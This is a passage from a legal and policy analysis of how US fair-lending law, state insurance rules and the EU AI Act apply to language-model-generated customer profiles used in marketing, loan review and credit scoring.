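The CFPB bases its argument mainly on the wording of the Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment law in *Griggs* refers to consequences because it forbids practices that "adversely affect" someone's status as an employee. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis.

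The agency also worries that lenders that fear liability for unequal outcomes may start considering race when they design their policies, which the Act is supposed to prevent. They may also avoid cheaper or better methods because they can't predict how those methods will affect each group.

Opponents rely more on what Congress intended. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B the following year. NCLC points out that Congress has amended the Act many times since and never removed the test.

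The credit law's wording supports the CFPB's reading, but its history supports the agency's opponents. In recent decades the Supreme Court has usually put wording first. But in *Inclusive Communities* it also gave weight to Congress having amended the housing law after the federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under it. The two sides disagree about whether the credit law has a similar record: NCLC says 50 years of precedent consistently supports such claims, while the CFPB says no court has specifically decided the question. Judges don't have to accept the agency's reading, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether they will.

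One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to drop policies that turn away good borrowers. The audit of online loans by Coots and colleagues casts doubt on this claim, because a lender that checked only accuracy would have had little reason to look for the errors they found.

### Two lawsuits and a retreat from enforcement

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first lawsuit's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in Washington, D.C., on May 27. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software. Both companies could lose business if lenders test less.

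The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. According to NCLC's summary of the complaint, they argue that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, didn't adequately analyze costs and benefits, and had an acting director who lacked the authority to issue the rule. The CFPB replies that the number and depth of the comments show that people had enough time. A judge could strike down the rule on procedural grounds without deciding whether the Act covers effects. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to block the rule temporarily, so it took effect on schedule.

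The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The suit challenges all three changes. NCLC is one of the two organizations representing the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from lawyers for one side of the case.

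A lender that stops testing while these cases continue takes less risk under this Act than it might seem to. The Act protects lenders from civil liability for anything they do in good faith reliance on the CFPB's official interpretations, even if a court later rejects them. It does not protect them from claims under housing law or state law.

Other federal agencies have made similar changes. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many lenders that aren't banks, ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims. On May 1 the CFPB had also reduced the data lenders must report on small-business loans. Under its *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for denial, so outsiders will find it harder to test those loans for discrimination.

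### Housing law and state law

The Fair Housing Act still lets borrowers bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court recognized these claims in *Inclusive Communities*, and the department can't overrule that decision.

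The Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't list, but it leaves out age and marital status, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does list. If the dental hygienist's profile described a "recently separated parent", a mortgage lender would have to consider the effect of the word "parent" under the Fair Housing Act and how it treated a separated applicant under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

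For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, disparate-impact claims now depend mostly on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

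A state can also penalize a lender for failing to test. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One disputed variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

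The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

This objection is strong against a lender that sets different cutoffs for different groups, but weaker against one that switches from free descriptions to a fixed template. The second lender used data on race or sex to compare the two methods, but it then treats every applicant the same way without knowing anyone's group. Courts would have to decide whether choosing a method for its effect on a group is itself discrimination.

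### Insurance rules that ask for proxy tests

Two states, including Colorado, have gone further with insurance than with lending. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, a 2021 law, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes. This data includes purchasing habits and occupation, which are also the main elements of the generated profiles described earlier. The law covers marketing as well as underwriting and pricing.

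Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers in 2023. Insurers would have used BIFSG to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compared approval rates by race. If a group's rate differed significantly from white applicants' and the gap was at least five percentage points, the insurer would have had to investigate whether its outside data caused the gap. Errors in the BIFSG estimates could have made a gap look larger or smaller than it was.

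New York's approach comes closer to a test for proxies. The state's Department of Financial Services, in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024), tells insurers not to use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that these don't act as proxies for protected classes in a way that leads to unfair or unlawful discrimination. Insurers should check for disproportionate effects, look for a legitimate explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. These are essentially the three steps of a disparate-impact claim, but the insurer has to complete them before anyone sues. The letter suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio, but doesn't set a passing score.

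Neither state's insurance rules bind lenders, but they show that a regulator can require evidence about proxies without first deciding which definition of a proxy is correct. The rules were written for variables and models, so an insurer could test each field it gives to a language model without testing the paragraph the model writes.

### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt.

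The developer of a high-risk system must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Before using the system, a lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

The Act helps with missing labels. It lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and only if synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be enough. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure. A developer could check the rows in a dataset thoroughly without running a leakage test on the text that a model writes from them.

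These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. Lenders should confirm that the postponement is in force before relying on the later date.

### Which uses of a profile do the rules cover?

The table applies these laws to the three ways in which a lender might use a generated profile.

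| Law | Written for marketing | Read by a loan officer | Fed into a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Mostly not covered, except for existing borrowers | Covers different treatment | Covers stated attributes, and neutral phrases only if someone intended them as proxies |
| Fair Housing Act (home loans) | Covered | Covered, including effects | Covered, including effects |
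| State lending laws | Varies | Some cover effects | Some cover effects |
| Insurance rules (insurers only) | Colorado | Colorado and New York | Colorado and New York |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Probably high-risk | High-risk |

Consumers have the least protection in marketing. The CFPB's commentary generally limits Regulation B to people who have requested or received credit. The ban on discouragement is an exception, but it now covers only statements, and encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging people outside the intended audience. A bank could therefore offer a new credit card only to customers tagged "education-investing parent", and the customers who never saw the offer would probably have no claim under the Act. NCLC expects more lenders to choose audiences this way, but notes that people can still challenge deliberate racial exclusion under older civil rights statutes,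 and exclusion from home loans under the Fair Housing Act.

The bank would have to be more careful with existing borrowers. If it used the same tag to decide which cardholders to offer a higher limit, the general ban on discrimination would probably apply, because cardholders have already received credit.

The AI Act has a similar gap, because it lists targeted job advertisements as high-risk but not loan advertisements. But a bank that later gave its marketing profiles to loan officers would change the system's purpose and could take on a developer's duties.

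When a loan officer reads the profile, US law covers more of what can go wrong. Disparate treatment doesn't have to be conscious, so a loan officer who reads "she" and unknowingly applies a higher standard has broken the law. The commentary also gives the example of a lender that asks a minority applicant for more documents than a similar nonminority applicant. So a lender could be liable for acting on extra requests to investigate minority applicants, like those in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, even if approval rates were equal.

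Several narrower rules in the CFPB's text fit language models well. A lender may not use assumptions or aggregate statistics about whether a category of people will have or raise children and lose income as a result. A language model that writes "may need further time away from work" about a young mother does roughly that, because it draws the inference from patterns it learned from other people. Lenders must also assess part-time income using the applicant's actual circumstances, not group statistics.

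Under a special rule for age, a loan officer may not base a decision on age itself but may use it to interpret other facts about the applicant. For example, a short time at an address could mean that an elderly applicant has recently retired. A tag like "financially-literate middle-aged retail investor" gives the officer an age group without any such reason to consider it.

The EU's AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, but not if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their behavior or finances. A model that writes customer profiles would probably not qualify for the exemption, even if a loan officer makes the decision.

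A scoring model that takes the profile as input may not use any protected attribute except age as a variable. A profile that contains "she" or "recently divorced" gives the model sex or marital status in words. A lender would struggle to defend this, and can check for it by searching the text. But under the 2026 rule, the lender would be liable for phrases such as "careful with money" only if someone had intended them to work as proxies, even if a leakage classifier could recover sex from the profiles almost perfectly.

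A lender that uses a language model could lose even the exception that lets scoring systems use age as a variable. The exception covers only systems that meet statistical standards and are based on data about past applicants. A general-purpose language model that approves or rejects loans from profiles, without having been fitted to such data, would probably count as a "judgmental system" under Regulation B, as a loan officer does. It could then use age only to interpret other facts about the applicant. If a profile included "middle-aged", the lender would have to show that the model had used the description only in that way.
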